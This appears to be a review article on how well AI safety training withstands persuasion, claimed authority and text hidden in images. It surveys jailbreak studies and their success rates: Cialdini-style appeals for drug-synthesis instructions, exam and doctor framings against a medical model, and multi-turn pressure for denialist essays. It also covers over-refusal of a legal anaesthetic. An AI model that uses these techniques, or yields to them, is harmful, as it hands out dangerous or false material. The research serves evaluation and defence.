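# How well AI safety behaviour withstands persuasion and misleading images, audio and documents

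## Safety behaviour, persuasion and misleading inputs

Large language models are programs that write text in response to text, and many now also accept images, recordings and documents. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as help with fraud, and to handle others with care, for instance by adding a warning to medical advice. Safety behaviour is how a model responds to a request its rules forbid or restrict. It may refuse, help with the safe part, or comply. A jailbreak is an attempt to get the forbidden help anyway. Some jailbreaks use strings of nonsense characters found by computer search. The research here concerns more ordinary inputs, such as arguments, flattery or claims of authority from a user, or an image, recording, document or screen that misrepresents the situation.

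A model may give no forbidden help because it recognised the request and refused it, or because it failed to make out the picture. Many tests score these two cases the same, which makes their results harder to interpret than they seem.

### How a model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next word over a very large body of text. It can then continue almost anything, including text its developer would not want it to write, so the developer trains it further. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence as supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, often followed by preference training, which makes the kind of answer that people rated higher more likely. The model can learn to refuse at both stages. Because this leaves a tendency spread through the model's weights, the numbers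 that determine its behaviour, rather than a list of forbidden requests to look up, a change of wording can change whether it refuses.

Many companies also put separate filters around the model. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) distinguishes this flagging and filtering of inputs and outputs from training the model itself. A filter is typically a second, smaller model that reads the user's message before the main model does, or the answer before the user sees it, and blocks what it classes as harmful. A researcher who tests a commercial product may therefore be measuring the model and its filters together, while one who downloads the weights and runs them without filters measures the model alone. Both layers can also be too cautious. Over-refusal, the refusal of an acceptable request, goes undetected by a test made up only of harmful requests, because a system that refused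 everything would get a perfect score.

### How an image reaches the language model

A vision-language model takes both images and text as input and answers in text. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical parts as an image encoder, a connector and a language model, which is usually an existing model that has already had safety training.

LLaVA, an open model from 2023, is the standard worked example, and *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) sets out its steps. Software crops the picture to a square, resizes it and divides it into 576 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers. Typed text goes through something similar, since a language model splits it into short pieces called tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers, its embedding. The connector converts the patch lists into lists of that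 same length, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper that introduced LLaVA, calls language embedding tokens. Write E_A for the 576 visual tokens and E_T for the embeddings of M text tokens. The language model then receives

X = [E_A ; E_T],

a single sequence of 576 + M items, and writes its answer from the whole of it. Other designs blend the image in deeper inside the language model. Sound takes a comparable route in the general scheme of Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*: each kind of input has its own encoder, a fusion step combines the results, and a decoder produces the output.

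In LLaVA's first training stage, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), the encoder and the language model stay fixed while the connector learns from captioned pictures, until the language model can reproduce the captions. This teaches the system to match a picture of a bicycle with the word "bicycle", but not when to refuse a request. Any refusals the language model learned came from training on typed text, and they may or may not carry over when the same content arrives as visual tokens.

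### Persuaded, misled, or unable to read

Suppose a school gives its pupils a homework assistant with one rule: no answers to the weekly quiz before Friday.

On Wednesday a pupil writes that people learn more from a worked answer than from a failed attempt, so giving the answer now would serve the quiz's purpose. This is persuasion because the pupil gives the model reasons to break the rule, and everything the pupil says may be true.

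A second pupil uploads a photograph of a staff card and asks for the answer sheet. The photograph misleads the model about who is asking. If teachers may have the answers, the model could hand them over while following the rule for teachers. Its mistake would be to treat a photograph of a card as proof that the sender is a teacher.

A third pupil photographs the quiz in bad light, and the model replies that the picture shows a sheet of lined paper on a desk. It gives no answers because the photo was too hard to read, so the rule played no part.

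("Belief" and "understand" are shorthand. They mean only that the model's output reflects what the input contains, for example that it can state whose name is on the card.)

Published classifications draw the line between persuasion and misleading input in different places. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists misrepresentation and false information as persuasion techniques, alongside logical appeals and compliments. Giarrusso and colleagues count an appeal to expert authority as persuasion but put a claim to administrator rights in a separate family, privilege escalation. The distinction between a reason and a falsehood is still useful because the remedies differ. A system can check a staff card against a staff list, but with a good argument there may be nothing to check, and the model has to follow the rule anyway.

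In all three cases, the person making the request is the one trying to get round the rule. In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model reads while working for a user. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a recipe page that contains a line telling AI assistants to recommend a certain brand of pan. Jain and colleagues, who sort attacks by their aim, treat this hijacking of control as separate from both jailbreaks and attacks that make a model misperceive its input. For text inside images, Gong and colleagues describe the planted text in prompt injection as being in a "power struggle" with the user's own words, whereas in their jailbreak the typed text and the text in the image work together.

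Most of the evidence is about images or video, which feature in 58 of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues characterise in full. Only 9 of the 65 involve audio.

### What a test counts

The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Because a large test can produce hundreds of thousands of answers, researchers mostly use a judge model to decide which attacks succeeded. A judge model scores other models' answers as harmful or safe.

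Studies differ in the score they count as a successful attack. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5. In *MMJailBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 rate answers, also on a five-point scale, and counted a 4 or a 5. Two papers can therefore report different attack success rates for identical answers. The judges agree fairly well with people. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier work in which a GPT-4 judge reached a kappa of 0.792 with human annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

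The score's omissions are a more serious problem. Whether the model understood the request is separate from whether it complied, so there are four possible outcomes, shown here for the school assistant.

| | Did not comply | Complied |
|---|---|---|
| **Understood** | Declines until Friday and offers a hint | Recognises the quiz and gives the answers |
| **Did not understand** | Describes a sheet of paper | Takes the quiz for an ordinary worksheet and solves it |

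Only the top left-hand cell is evidence that the safety behaviour held. The cell below it is a harmless misunderstanding, where the answer is safe only because the model did not understand the request. In the bottom right-hand cell, the model does something forbidden without recognising that it is forbidden, a failure that calls for better perception more than firmer refusals. The model that read the staff card correctly and was deceived by it belongs in the top row, because "understood" covers what the input contains and what the user wants, not whether the card is genuine.

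An attack success rate measures how often a model complies with forbidden requests, without accounting for whether it understood them. Suppose two models each receive 100 forbidden requests drawn as text in images. One reads all of them and complies with 20, while the other can read only 25 and complies with 20 of those. Both score 20 per cent, though the second complied with 80 per cent of the requests it could read. A better image encoder might make the second model far more dangerous without any change to its refusal training. A conditional attack success rate, calculated only over inputs the model is judged to have understood, would show this difference.

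*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tested twelve models and counted any answer that did not address the request as safe. Some models scored well because they misread the text or the picture, others because they described the image when they should have declined, and others because their narrow training left their answers too thin to be useful. The researchers concluded that such models only appear secure, and added a refusal rate, the share of answers that open with a refusal. LLaVA-1.5 seldom refused and was easy to attack. IDEFICS, another open model, counted as safe because its answers were unrelated to the request. None of the twelve had both a low attack success rate and a high refusal rate. Adding the refusal rate improves the evaluation, but it is a rough measure. It misses models that help safely without an opening refusal, and it counts refusals from models that may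 barely understand what they are refusing.

A study's labels determine whether readers can tell a refusal from a failure to understand the prompt. Wei and colleagues used three labels, one of which, "unclear", covered answers from a model that had not understood the prompt. Zeng and colleagues counted every answer their judge rated from 1 to 4 as a refusal, so muddled answers were counted together with firm refusals.

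Newer models still have this problem. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models and reported a relevance rate, the share of answers that address the request at all, to separate real refusals from evasive or invented answers. The rate ranged from about 70 to 91 per cent, depending on the model. The remaining 9 to 30 per cent of answers did not address the request, and an ordinary test would count the harmless ones as safe.

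### Where the research began

Wei and colleagues offered two explanations of why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. A model is trained both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and a user can word a request so that these objectives conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation. General training covers many more kinds of input than safety training does, so a model may be able to read a form of text in which it was never trained to refuse.

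They tested the two ideas by using them to build new attacks against GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. Attacks of this kind succeeded on all 32 requests in a set taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. For competing objectives, they also changed the wording that, according to the theory, caused the failures, and the models stopped giving the forbidden answers. These results are decent support for the theory because they match its predictions. They do not show that these are the only causes, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the pair a prominent hypothesis about failures that researchers do not understand well.

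Persuasion fits best under the first explanation and images under the second. The second also complicates the table above, because a model too weak to read an unusual input is protected from this kind of failure. Wei and colleagues argued that larger scale might make mismatched generalisation worse unless safety training broadened as models became more capable.

Research specifically on persuasion took shape with a taxonomy by Zeng and colleagues, who drew 40 techniques in 13 groups from psychology, marketing and other social sciences. Each technique has a definition and an everyday example, such as a logical appeal that urges a smoker to quit by citing the risk of lung cancer and the damage that stopping would reverse. They then trained a model to rewrite harmful requests using these techniques, and reported success rates above 92 per cent on Llama 2 7B Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in ten trials.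 This result is for 2023-era models, and the procedure tried different techniques in turn, so it is a better measure of what a persistent user could achieve than of how well a single argument works. A persuasive rewrite also changes the length, tone and context of a request along with its reasoning. Isolating the effect of persuasion therefore requires a matched control, which is a prompt that is similar in those respects but lacks the persuasive element. Later experiments have used such controls.

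FigStep was the first benchmark to present whole requests as text in images. Gong and colleagues had GPT-4 generate 500 harmful questions on ten topics, reviewed them by hand, and put the forbidden wording in a picture, with only neutral text in the typed message. The attack succeeded 82.5 per cent of the time on average across six open models. Their explanation is that training had aligned the visual tokens with the language model's word embeddings in meaning but not in safety, which makes this a case of mismatched generalisation in images.

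MM-SafetyBench, from the same month, tested the effect of adding a picture related to the question's topic. It has 1,680 questions with three images each: a generated picture, the key phrase drawn as text, and the two combined. On the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, the average attack success rate was 41 per cent for typed questions alone, 45 per cent with the generated picture and 72 per cent with the drawn phrase. Five of the thirteen categories cover political opinions and legal, financial or health advice, where an answer could count as unsafe for lacking a disclaimer, and the model failed most of those questions without an image. Across the other eight categories, the average rose much more, from about 11 per cent for typed questions to 55 per cent with the drawn phrase. Liu and colleagues also reworded the typed question to point at the image, so the increase cannot be attributed to the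 image alone.

Shi and colleagues checked the benchmark's pairs of generated pictures and text by hand and kept only 430, dropping those that failed to convey the intended request. A model's passing result on such a pair is very little evidence that it behaves safely.

Results for newer models vary widely. Wang and colleagues tested 16 of them on the same 16,320 combinations of request, framing (the wording and scenario around an unchanged request), image and instruction carrier (the form in which the instruction arrives). The average attack success rate was 2.17 per cent for GPT-5, 8.96 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 78.38 per cent for GLM-4.6V. Across all models, text drawn in images, the weak point in 2023, succeeded less often than the same text typed, at 40.59 against 50.70 per cent. However, FigStep compared drawn text with a weaker baseline, a plain typed question, whereas Wang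 and colleagues put every request, typed or drawn, inside a framing chosen to make compliance more likely.

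## Experiments that add persuasion to an otherwise matched request

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, *PNAS*, May 2026) reports a large experiment with matched controls. The experiment tested seven principles of influence that the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author, originally set out for people.

### Seven principles, three models

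The team asked Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic), GPT-5 mini (OpenAI) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) how to make a regulated substance. All three are reasoning models, which write out some working before they answer.

To choose the substances, the researchers started from the US federal drug schedules and a government list of regulated chemicals. They sorted the candidates by pharmacological type and piloted each one. They then took one substance that the models neither always refused nor always helped with from each of six types: steroids, opioids, stimulants, barbiturates, benzodiazepines and precursor chemicals.

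Each principle had one pair of prompts, a persuasive version and a control of similar length, tone and context. Three models, six substances, seven principles and two versions make 252 combinations. Each combination was run in 500 conversations, for a total of 126,000.

Compliance was 35.3 per cent with the control prompts and 51.3 per cent with the persuasive ones, a rise of 16 percentage points. The probability of compliance rose by a factor of about 1.45, and the odds by a factor of 1.9. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, an article from the business school where several of the researchers work, slightly overstates this by saying the odds more than doubled.

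| Principle | The human tendency | What the persuasive version changed | Control | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Deferring to experts and officials | A famous scientist asks, where a stranger asked in the control | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | Staying consistent with earlier actions | The model has already answered an easier, related question | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | Helping people who are pleasant to us | Praise for the model's explanations | 19% | 26% |
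| Reciprocity | Returning favours | The user put more effort into a favour | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Valuing what is about to run out | A sign that time is short | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | Doing what others do | A remark that many students want the same thing | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | Favouring one's own group | A relative asks, where a stranger asked in the control | 23% | 45% |

Each percentage in the table is based on 9,000 conversations. Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of model and principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant. Individual combinations could rise much more than the average. Unity raised compliance by 22 points on average, but for the steroid it raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6 to 66 per cent, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

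### What counted as compliance

Newer models often give partial answers, so a judge model scored each reply on three levels. A refusal counted as no compliance, a reply that named ingredients but withheld details such as quantities or temperatures counted as partial compliance, and a step-by-step method with specific figures counted as full compliance. The judge model's scores correlated with those of two human raters at about 0.73.

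That check is respectable but limited. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, reports that the raters looked at a random sample of 70 conversations. With a sample that small, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.8. Correlation also measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a judge that consistently scored one level too high could still correlate strongly with the raters.

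A bigger question is how the team combined three levels of compliance into one percentage. Its online summary gives a single compliance rate without explaining how partial answers were counted. Dolan writes that the models complied "in some capacity" in 35.3 per cent of the control conversations, which suggests that partial and full answers both count. If so, some of the 16-point rise may come from refusals that turned into vague outlines. The rise in complete recipes could be smaller than 16 points, or larger if persuasion also turned partial answers into full ones. The scale also measures how specific an answer is, so a detailed recipe with the wrong chemistry would still count as full compliance.

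Misunderstanding is less of a concern here than in tests with images, because the request is a short typed question and several of the refusals that the researchers quote correctly identify the substance as controlled. Compliance is harder to interpret. The summary mentions no test of comprehension, and a model might answer because it failed to recognise an obscure compound as regulated. However, that failure would affect the control and persuasive versions alike, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

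### How well the pairs match

The seven control prompts make the same request of the same models, yet compliance ranged from 19 per cent for the liking control to 57 per cent for the social-proof control. This 38-point spread comes from the setting and wording of the controls, and it is larger than the rise any of the seven principles produced. The social-proof control, for example, already mentions that university courses discuss the topic. The context of a request can evidently matter as much as the persuasion, which supports using matched controls and makes the principles hard to rank. Meincke and colleagues also warn against ranking them, because the effects varied a lot with how they worded each principle.

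The match is weakest for commitment, which has the largest effect. The control is the question alone, while the persuasive version adds an earlier exchange in which the model has fully answered a similar question. The two therefore differ in length and context as well as in any sense of commitment, and the persuasive version is a case of pressure over several turns. The average rise across the other six principles is about 12 points.

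The study is also narrower than its number of conversations suggests, because the researchers tested only one pair of wordings per principle. Running the same prompt hundreds of times gives a precise estimate for that prompt, but the sample for a claim about persuasion in general is only seven pairs. The persuasive wording increased compliance in all seven, which would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time if increases and decreases were equally likely.

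Even that calculation depends on the researchers not having adjusted the wordings to get an effect, and they did adjust them somewhat. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that newer models often detected a persuasion tactic and then complied far less, so they had to make their appeals subtler. For instance, they buried the time pressure among dull technical details. The 16 points therefore reflect what fairly well-crafted persuasion can do. A user's first clumsy attempt at flattery might have no effect or make the model less likely to comply.

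The choice of substances matters in a similar way. Persuasion cannot raise the compliance rate on a request that a model always answers, and it may not raise the rate on one that the model always refuses unless the persuasion is very strong. The team chose substances between these extremes, which made the experiment sensitive but meant that it measured the effect only where the models were already inconsistent. We therefore cannot conclude from the result whether persuasion would work on requests that models reliably refuse, which are often the ones developers care about most.

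### Why the 2025 effect was larger

An earlier version of the experiment, reported in *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), found a much larger effect. It tested GPT-4o mini, an older model that does not reason before it answers, in 28,000 conversations that asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a local anaesthetic. Adding persuasion raised compliance from 33.3 to 72.0 per cent.

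The smaller effect in 2026 may reflect differences between the studies rather than models becoming more than twice as resistant within a year. The researchers suggest that the old model was more easily persuaded because it was smaller and did not reason, and that insulting someone is an easier request. The insult cannot be the main reason, because compliance with the drug request alone rose from 38.5 to 76.5 per cent, almost exactly as much as for the insult.

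But the drug request was easy too. Fortune (2025) notes that the anaesthetic is legal, and some of the refusals printed in the paper wrongly group it with controlled substances. Persuasion that overturns such a refusal arguably corrects an over-refusal, but the 2025 study counts it as a safety failure.

The scoring also changed, from a yes-or-no judgement to three levels, as did the wording of the prompts. In the drug half of the 2025 study, naming a well-known AI developer instead of an unknown person raised compliance from 4.7 to 95.2 per cent. The 2026 prompts used a different scene with a famous scientist, and compliance rose by only 10 points. Praise had no effect on the drug request in 2025 because the model already complied with the control 99.9 per cent of the time. Because the model, request, wording and scale all changed together, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference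 between 39 and 16 points comes from safer models.

Two further results in the 2025 paper suggest that its headline figure is high. On five more requests (three insults and two drugs), compliance rose by an average of 28 percentage points over 70,000 conversations. The researchers also ran a pilot on GPT-4o, a larger model that, like GPT-4o mini, does not reason before answering. They tried seven requests with each of the seven principles. In 22 of the 49 combinations, the model either always complied with the control or always refused both versions. The researchers excluded these combinations, and compliance in the rest rose from 23 to 33 per cent. If the excluded combinations are counted as showing no rise, the average rise across all 49 is about 6 points.

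So the effect can shrink a great deal without reasoning. The 2026 study cannot show what reasoning contributes, because all three models had it switched on throughout. It does show that reasoning does not make these models immune.

### An exam question and a doctor's word

Medical advice provides a different kind of test because it involves questions that ordinary people might ask. MedGemma is a medical language model from Google whose weights anyone can download. *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B* (Buskila, 2026) tests five of the uses that Google's published description of the model rules out: giving exact doses, making definite diagnoses, prescribing treatment, judging whether two drugs are safe together, and telling someone that they can skip emergency care.

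Buskila wrote 50 questions on each topic, presented every question in six ways and ran each version three times, for a total of 4,500 answers. The attack success rate was 29.0 per cent for the plain questions. It rose to 53.1 per cent when the user claimed that the question came from a medical licensing exam, and to 43.7 per cent when the user attributed unsafe advice to a doctor and asked whether the model agreed. Repeating the question three times gave a rate of 37.3 per cent. The other two versions added a bare command. The rate was 32.7 per cent when the command was to disregard what the model knows, and 32.1 per cent when it was to answer the question.

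The averages conceal large differences between topics.

| Topic | Plain question | Exam framing | Doctor's authority | Command to disregard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 33% | 84% | 59% | 52% |
| Dosage | 17% | 71% | 36% | 18% |
| Treatment | 5% | 18% | 47% | 3% |
| Skipping emergency care | 2% | 1% | 25% | 0% |
| Combining two drugs | 87% | 91% | 51% | 91% |

Buskila concludes that insistence barely matters and that making a request look legitimate does. The second claim is well supported, but the first needs some qualification. Neither command had a significant effect in the paired tests, which reduce the three answers to each version of a question to a majority vote. Both had a significant effect in the paper's regression, which uses every answer (p = 0.011 and 0.034). On most topics the commands had no effect, and almost all of the small average increase came from diagnosis, where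 each command raised the rate by at least 15 points.

Buskila compares each of these framings with the bare question, so they have no strictly matched controls. The commands are a rough substitute because they also add a sentence to the question. Their small average effect makes it unlikely that the extra text alone explains the exam result.

The scoring is less reliable than in the *PNAS* study. Three automated judges agreed on only 36.1 per cent of the answers, with a kappa of 0.26. Buskila argues that changing the judge alters the percentages but not the order of the framings. This is roughly right for the exam framing, which all three judges scored above the plain question. But it does not hold for the doctor's authority framing, which one judge ranked first and another ranked last, below the plain question. The third judge, a language model that produced the headline figures, ranked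 it second.

A scoring problem may also explain the oddest number in the table, the fall from 87 to 51 per cent when a doctor has supposedly approved a combination of drugs. Buskila's explanation, which may be right, is that asking the model whether it agrees invites it to disagree. But the judge is told to count any definite verdict on the combination as a violation, and is also told that when the user states a piece of advice, the model violates the rule only if it endorses that advice or gives it as its own. A model that firmly told the user the doctor was wrong could therefore count as unsafe under the first instruction and safe under the second.

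Many of the verdicts on drug combinations were also medically correct, so Buskila describes the success rate as a measure of how well the model follows its policy, not how much harm it does. Some failures were clearly dangerous, though. When the request was framed as an exam, the model invented a dose of a blood thinner for an infant, and when the request invoked a doctor's authority, it endorsed staying at home after a prolonged seizure.

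*Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* found the same effect of authority in a much larger study of more than ten million clinical decisions. Models gave harmful outputs most often when the prompt conveyed authority or offered to take responsibility, and least often with control prompts. The differences between conditions were small but very consistent, so Buskila's 15-point increase may be unusually large.

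### Persuasion or a false statement of fact

One way to decide whether the exam framing counts as persuasion is to ask what the model should do if the user's claim were true.

If the question did come from an exam, naming the most likely disease would be reasonable, because the rule exists to stop the model from diagnosing patients and an exam question involves no real patient. A model that accepts the claim has been misled about the situation, like the school assistant that accepted a photograph of a staff card.

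The doctor's advice is different because the model should not agree that someone should stay at home during a medical emergency, even if a doctor had said so. The claim gives the model a reason to defer but doesn't establish an exception to the rule. It is therefore persuasion in the narrower sense, even though it may also be a lie.

By this test, most of the prompts in the *PNAS* study are persuasion too. The rule stays the same even if a relative is asking, the user put effort into some notes or the system is about to restart. Social proof is a borderline case, because if a method really is standard teaching material, explaining it does less harm.

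Some of these prompts put the model in a short scene where it plays a student and another character asks the question. They do not present the actual user as a famous scientist. The control has the same scene, so the fiction itself cannot explain the rise. But the experiment does not show whether a real user who claimed to be an expert, or a member of some shared group, would get the same result.

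Developers lose little by training a model to keep to its rule despite a doctor's supposed approval, because the unsafe answer was never acceptable. But a model trained to distrust every mention of an exam would be useless to real medical students, because in an ordinary chat it can't tell them apart from other users.

### Which principles move which models

The most effective persuasion principle varies by model. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam, 2025) reports scores for how much harmful detail each of Cialdini's seven principles drew from six open models. Scarcity was the most effective for Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3, authority for Gemma and Phi-4, and unity for DeepSeek-R1. Authority was the least effective for Llama 3, and reciprocity for the other five.

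The paper's term for these rankings, "persuasive fingerprints", suggests more stability than the evidence shows. The comparison has no matched controls, and a principle may rank low because the rewritten requests expressed it badly. Commitment, for example, was tested with very different prompts here and in the two Wharton studies. Here it had to fit into a single rewritten message, and it ranked fifth or sixth for all six models. In both Wharton studies, the model had usually already answered a related question, and commitment was the strongest principle.

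The study's overall success rates need even more careful interpretation. It counted a request as successful if any one of seven persuasive versions worked, and compared this with a single attempt at the original. The success rate against Vicuna rose from 19 to 72 per cent. But seven independent attempts without persuasion, each with a 19 per cent chance, would succeed at least once about 78 per cent of the time. Repeated attempts at the same request are not fully independent, so this figure overstates the effect of repetition alone, but the comparison still provides little evidence that persuasion worked on Vicuna. The evidence is stronger for Phi-4, where the rate rose from under 1 per cent to 29 per cent, while seven independent attempts would have produced about 5 per cent.

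The *PNAS* study found positive effects for every principle in models from three developers, which is firmer evidence that susceptibility is widespread. It remains uncertain whether each model has a characteristic profile. Finding out would require testing many wordings of each principle, with matched controls, on every model.

### Why social cues might work

Meincke and colleagues say they do not know exactly why persuasion works on language models. The explanation they find most plausible is that models pick up human social patterns by learning to predict human writing, which is full of people deferring to experts, returning favours and treating family more leniently than strangers. Later in training, human raters reward answers that seem polite and cooperative, which may strengthen the same habits. The researchers call the result "parahuman" behaviour, meaning that the model acts as if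 it had human motives.

This fits the direction of the results better than their size, at least for the older model. According to the 2025 paper, its effects were about ten times as large as those typical of social science experiments. People defer to experts, but changing the name in an otherwise similar message rarely raises their compliance from 5 to 95 per cent, so GPT-4o mini did not accurately learn from human text how strongly people respond.

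Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that models became more likely to comply when told that a survey of people favoured complying, while a survey of AIs had no effect. This is evidence for the human-pattern account, because a model that had absorbed human social habits might well behave this way. However, Dolan gives no figures for the comparison, and the 2025 experiment did find an effect from reports about AIs. Its social-proof prompts told GPT-4o mini how often other language models had complied. When the stated share was high, compliance with the drug request rose from 1.0 to 17.5 per cent. Both findings could be correct, since they may concern different models, but the question remains open.

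Alternatively, the cues may work as evidence about the purpose of the request. A model has to guess from a few lines of text whether a question comes from a student, a patient or someone with bad intentions. Mentioning exams or university courses makes an innocent purpose more likely, and a model could respond to that without any deference. This seems the better explanation for MedGemma's exam result and perhaps for social proof. It does not explain the effect of scarcity, because a system restart is not evidence about the user's purpose.

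The effect of commitment may not need a social explanation either. Language models continue the text in front of them, and a detailed answer to one chemistry question is a strong cue to answer the next in the same way. The 2025 paper describes the effect partly in terms of which sequences of text tend to follow one another. An experimenter could test the two explanations by showing the model the same earlier answer but attributing it to someone else. If the model's consistency with its own behaviour matters, the effect should weaken.

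The backfire that Meincke and Shapiro describe can also be explained in two ways. They compare it to people resisting once they notice that someone is trying to influence them. But safety training could produce the same drop in compliance without any human-like resentment, because developers train models to recognise attempts at manipulation, and such an attempt is a good reason to suspect the request.

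Evidence on when in training these tendencies arise is indirect. A paper presented at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics gave models professional roles such as teacher and principal, and found that those in junior roles complied more readily with unsafe requests from a superior. Shafaqna's *AI chatbots mirror human power biases, study finds* reports that larger commercial models could partly suppress this bias when told to, while smaller and open ones mostly kept it. The article takes this as a sign that the bias emerges early in training. That is a reasonable guess, though small open models differ from large commercial ones in many other ways. A direct test would run the same matched prompts on one model at successive stages of its training. Only the developers of Claude, GPT and Gemini could do this with those models, because outsiders have access only to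 the finished versions.

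## Persuasion over a conversation, and persuasion about facts

Users can write back after a refusal. Most of the experiments above sent a single message, but the largest effect in the *PNAS* study came from commitment, where the model had answered a related question earlier in the conversation. Two studies from 2026 test longer conversations by having one model play the user and another the assistant.

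### Five turns of pressure

In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) had one model press another to write persuasive essays against well-established findings. The essays were to argue that evolution is false, that the Earth is flat, that humans are not changing the climate, that vaccines are unsafe, that racial groups differ in innate cognitive ability, and that the Holocaust did not happen.

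Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic), Qwen3.5-397B (Alibaba) and Grok 4.20 (xAI) each played both the user and the assistant, which makes nine pairings. The researchers ran ten five-turn conversations for each pairing and topic, 540 in all. The model playing the user had short instructions to state its position and ask for the essay, make a new argument each turn and, if the assistant kept refusing, recast the essay as the words of a fictional character. It had to come up with the arguments itself. Besides arguing about the topic, Opus made comparisons to other AI systems and appealed to a duty to let readers judge a view for themselves.

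Qwen3.5-397B also judged each whole conversation, counting it as a success if any of the assistant's five replies contained an essay for the false claim, even one with a disclaimer or in a character's voice. The table gives the success rate for each pairing, averaged over the six topics.

| Model playing the user | Grok as assistant | Qwen as assistant | Opus as assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 5% | 30% |
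| Qwen3.5-397B | 15% | 28% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 40% | 65% |

The topic mattered at least as much as the pairing. In 90 conversations per topic, the assistant wrote the essay 53 times on evolution, 49 on the flat Earth, 31 on climate, 11 on race, 10 on vaccines and once on the Holocaust. Each cell contains only ten conversations, so a result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10 to 60 per cent.

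These were ordinary typed requests, so the assistants are unlikely to have misunderstood them. However, some of the safe results are misleading because the model playing the user refused to ask. Nogueira and colleagues checked the opening messages and found that Qwen requested the Holocaust essay in none of 29 and the race essay in only 13 of 30. An assistant that never received the request is still scored as safe. Grok asked for the Holocaust essay in all 30 of its opening messages and Opus in about 25 of 30, and no assistant wrote it for either of them. That is good evidence of a firm refusal, although no successes in about 55 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of around 5 per cent.

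### What the arguments contributed

The assistant had written the essay in 6 per cent of conversations by the end of the first turn, 22 per cent by the end of the second and 26 per cent by the end of the third. The last two turns added only about 2 points. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that a single request is a poor test of whether a model will refuse. Their results support this, because a developer who looked only at the first reply would miss most of the failures.

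It is less clear that persuasion caused the rise. Later turns give the assistant more chances to comply, and the fictional character changes the framing of the request. The study has no matched control in which the user repeats the request, or suggests the fictional character, without arguing. The judge also accepted essays in a character's voice, and the reported rates would have been lower if it had rejected them. The researchers acknowledge this.

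The first-turn results also complicate their claim that the models refuse these essays when asked directly. Opus wrote the essay in its first reply in 17 per cent of its conversations as assistant, and these make up nearly all the first-turn successes. Most were about evolution, a topic on which Opus wrote the essay in all 30 conversations, and in its first reply in more than half of them. If a model usually grants a request at once, its rules probably don't forbid it, so Opus's evolution results are weak evidence about persuasion. The climate and flat-Earth results are more informative because first-turn essays on those topics were much rarer.

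Opus also sometimes complied only in part. In at least five of its ten climate conversations with another copy of itself, it wrote the full essay but kept a note calling it one-sided, even when the user repeatedly asked it to remove the note. The judge counted these conversations as successful persuasion. That seems right if the danger is that someone will circulate the essay, since they can delete the note first, but the note is more useful if the concern is that the essay will mislead the person who asked for it.

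The success rate also depended on which models played the user and the assistant. With Qwen3.5-397B as the assistant, the average success rate was 10 per cent when Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from an older generation, played the user, 27 or 28 per cent for three sizes of Qwen3.5, and 40 per cent for Opus. With Qwen2.5-7B as the assistant, every model that played the user succeeded at least 78 per cent of the time. Persuasion succeeded only slightly more often against Qwen3.5-4B, which is newer and smaller than Qwen2.5-7B, than against Qwen3.5-397B, which is about a hundred times larger. Newer training therefore seems to protect a model much more than size does, although the two generations differ in more than their refusal training.

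### One conversation or many attempts

*MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the baseline of direct requests that the essay study lacks. The researchers used MUSE, a platform for running and recording safety tests, to put 200 harmful requests to six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash. A judge model sorted the replies into five levels. The strict measure counts only full compliance, while the looser one also counts partial compliance, meaning an incomplete answer that someone could still act on.

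A direct typed request almost always failed. The researchers then gave another model up to ten turns to get the same help using one of three approaches. The table shows averages across the six models.

| Approach | Full compliance | Full or partial compliance |
|---|---|---|
| One direct request | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| High-pressure rhetoric in one conversation | 27.5% | 36.2% |
| Gradual escalation in one conversation | 28.5% | 72.6% |
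| Repeated rewriting, with a fresh start each time | 74.8% | 92.9% |

The most successful approach involved no conversation from the target's point of view. Each rewritten request arrived alone, and only the attacking model knew about the earlier failures. *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (2026) uses the same arrangement for questions of fact and writes it as

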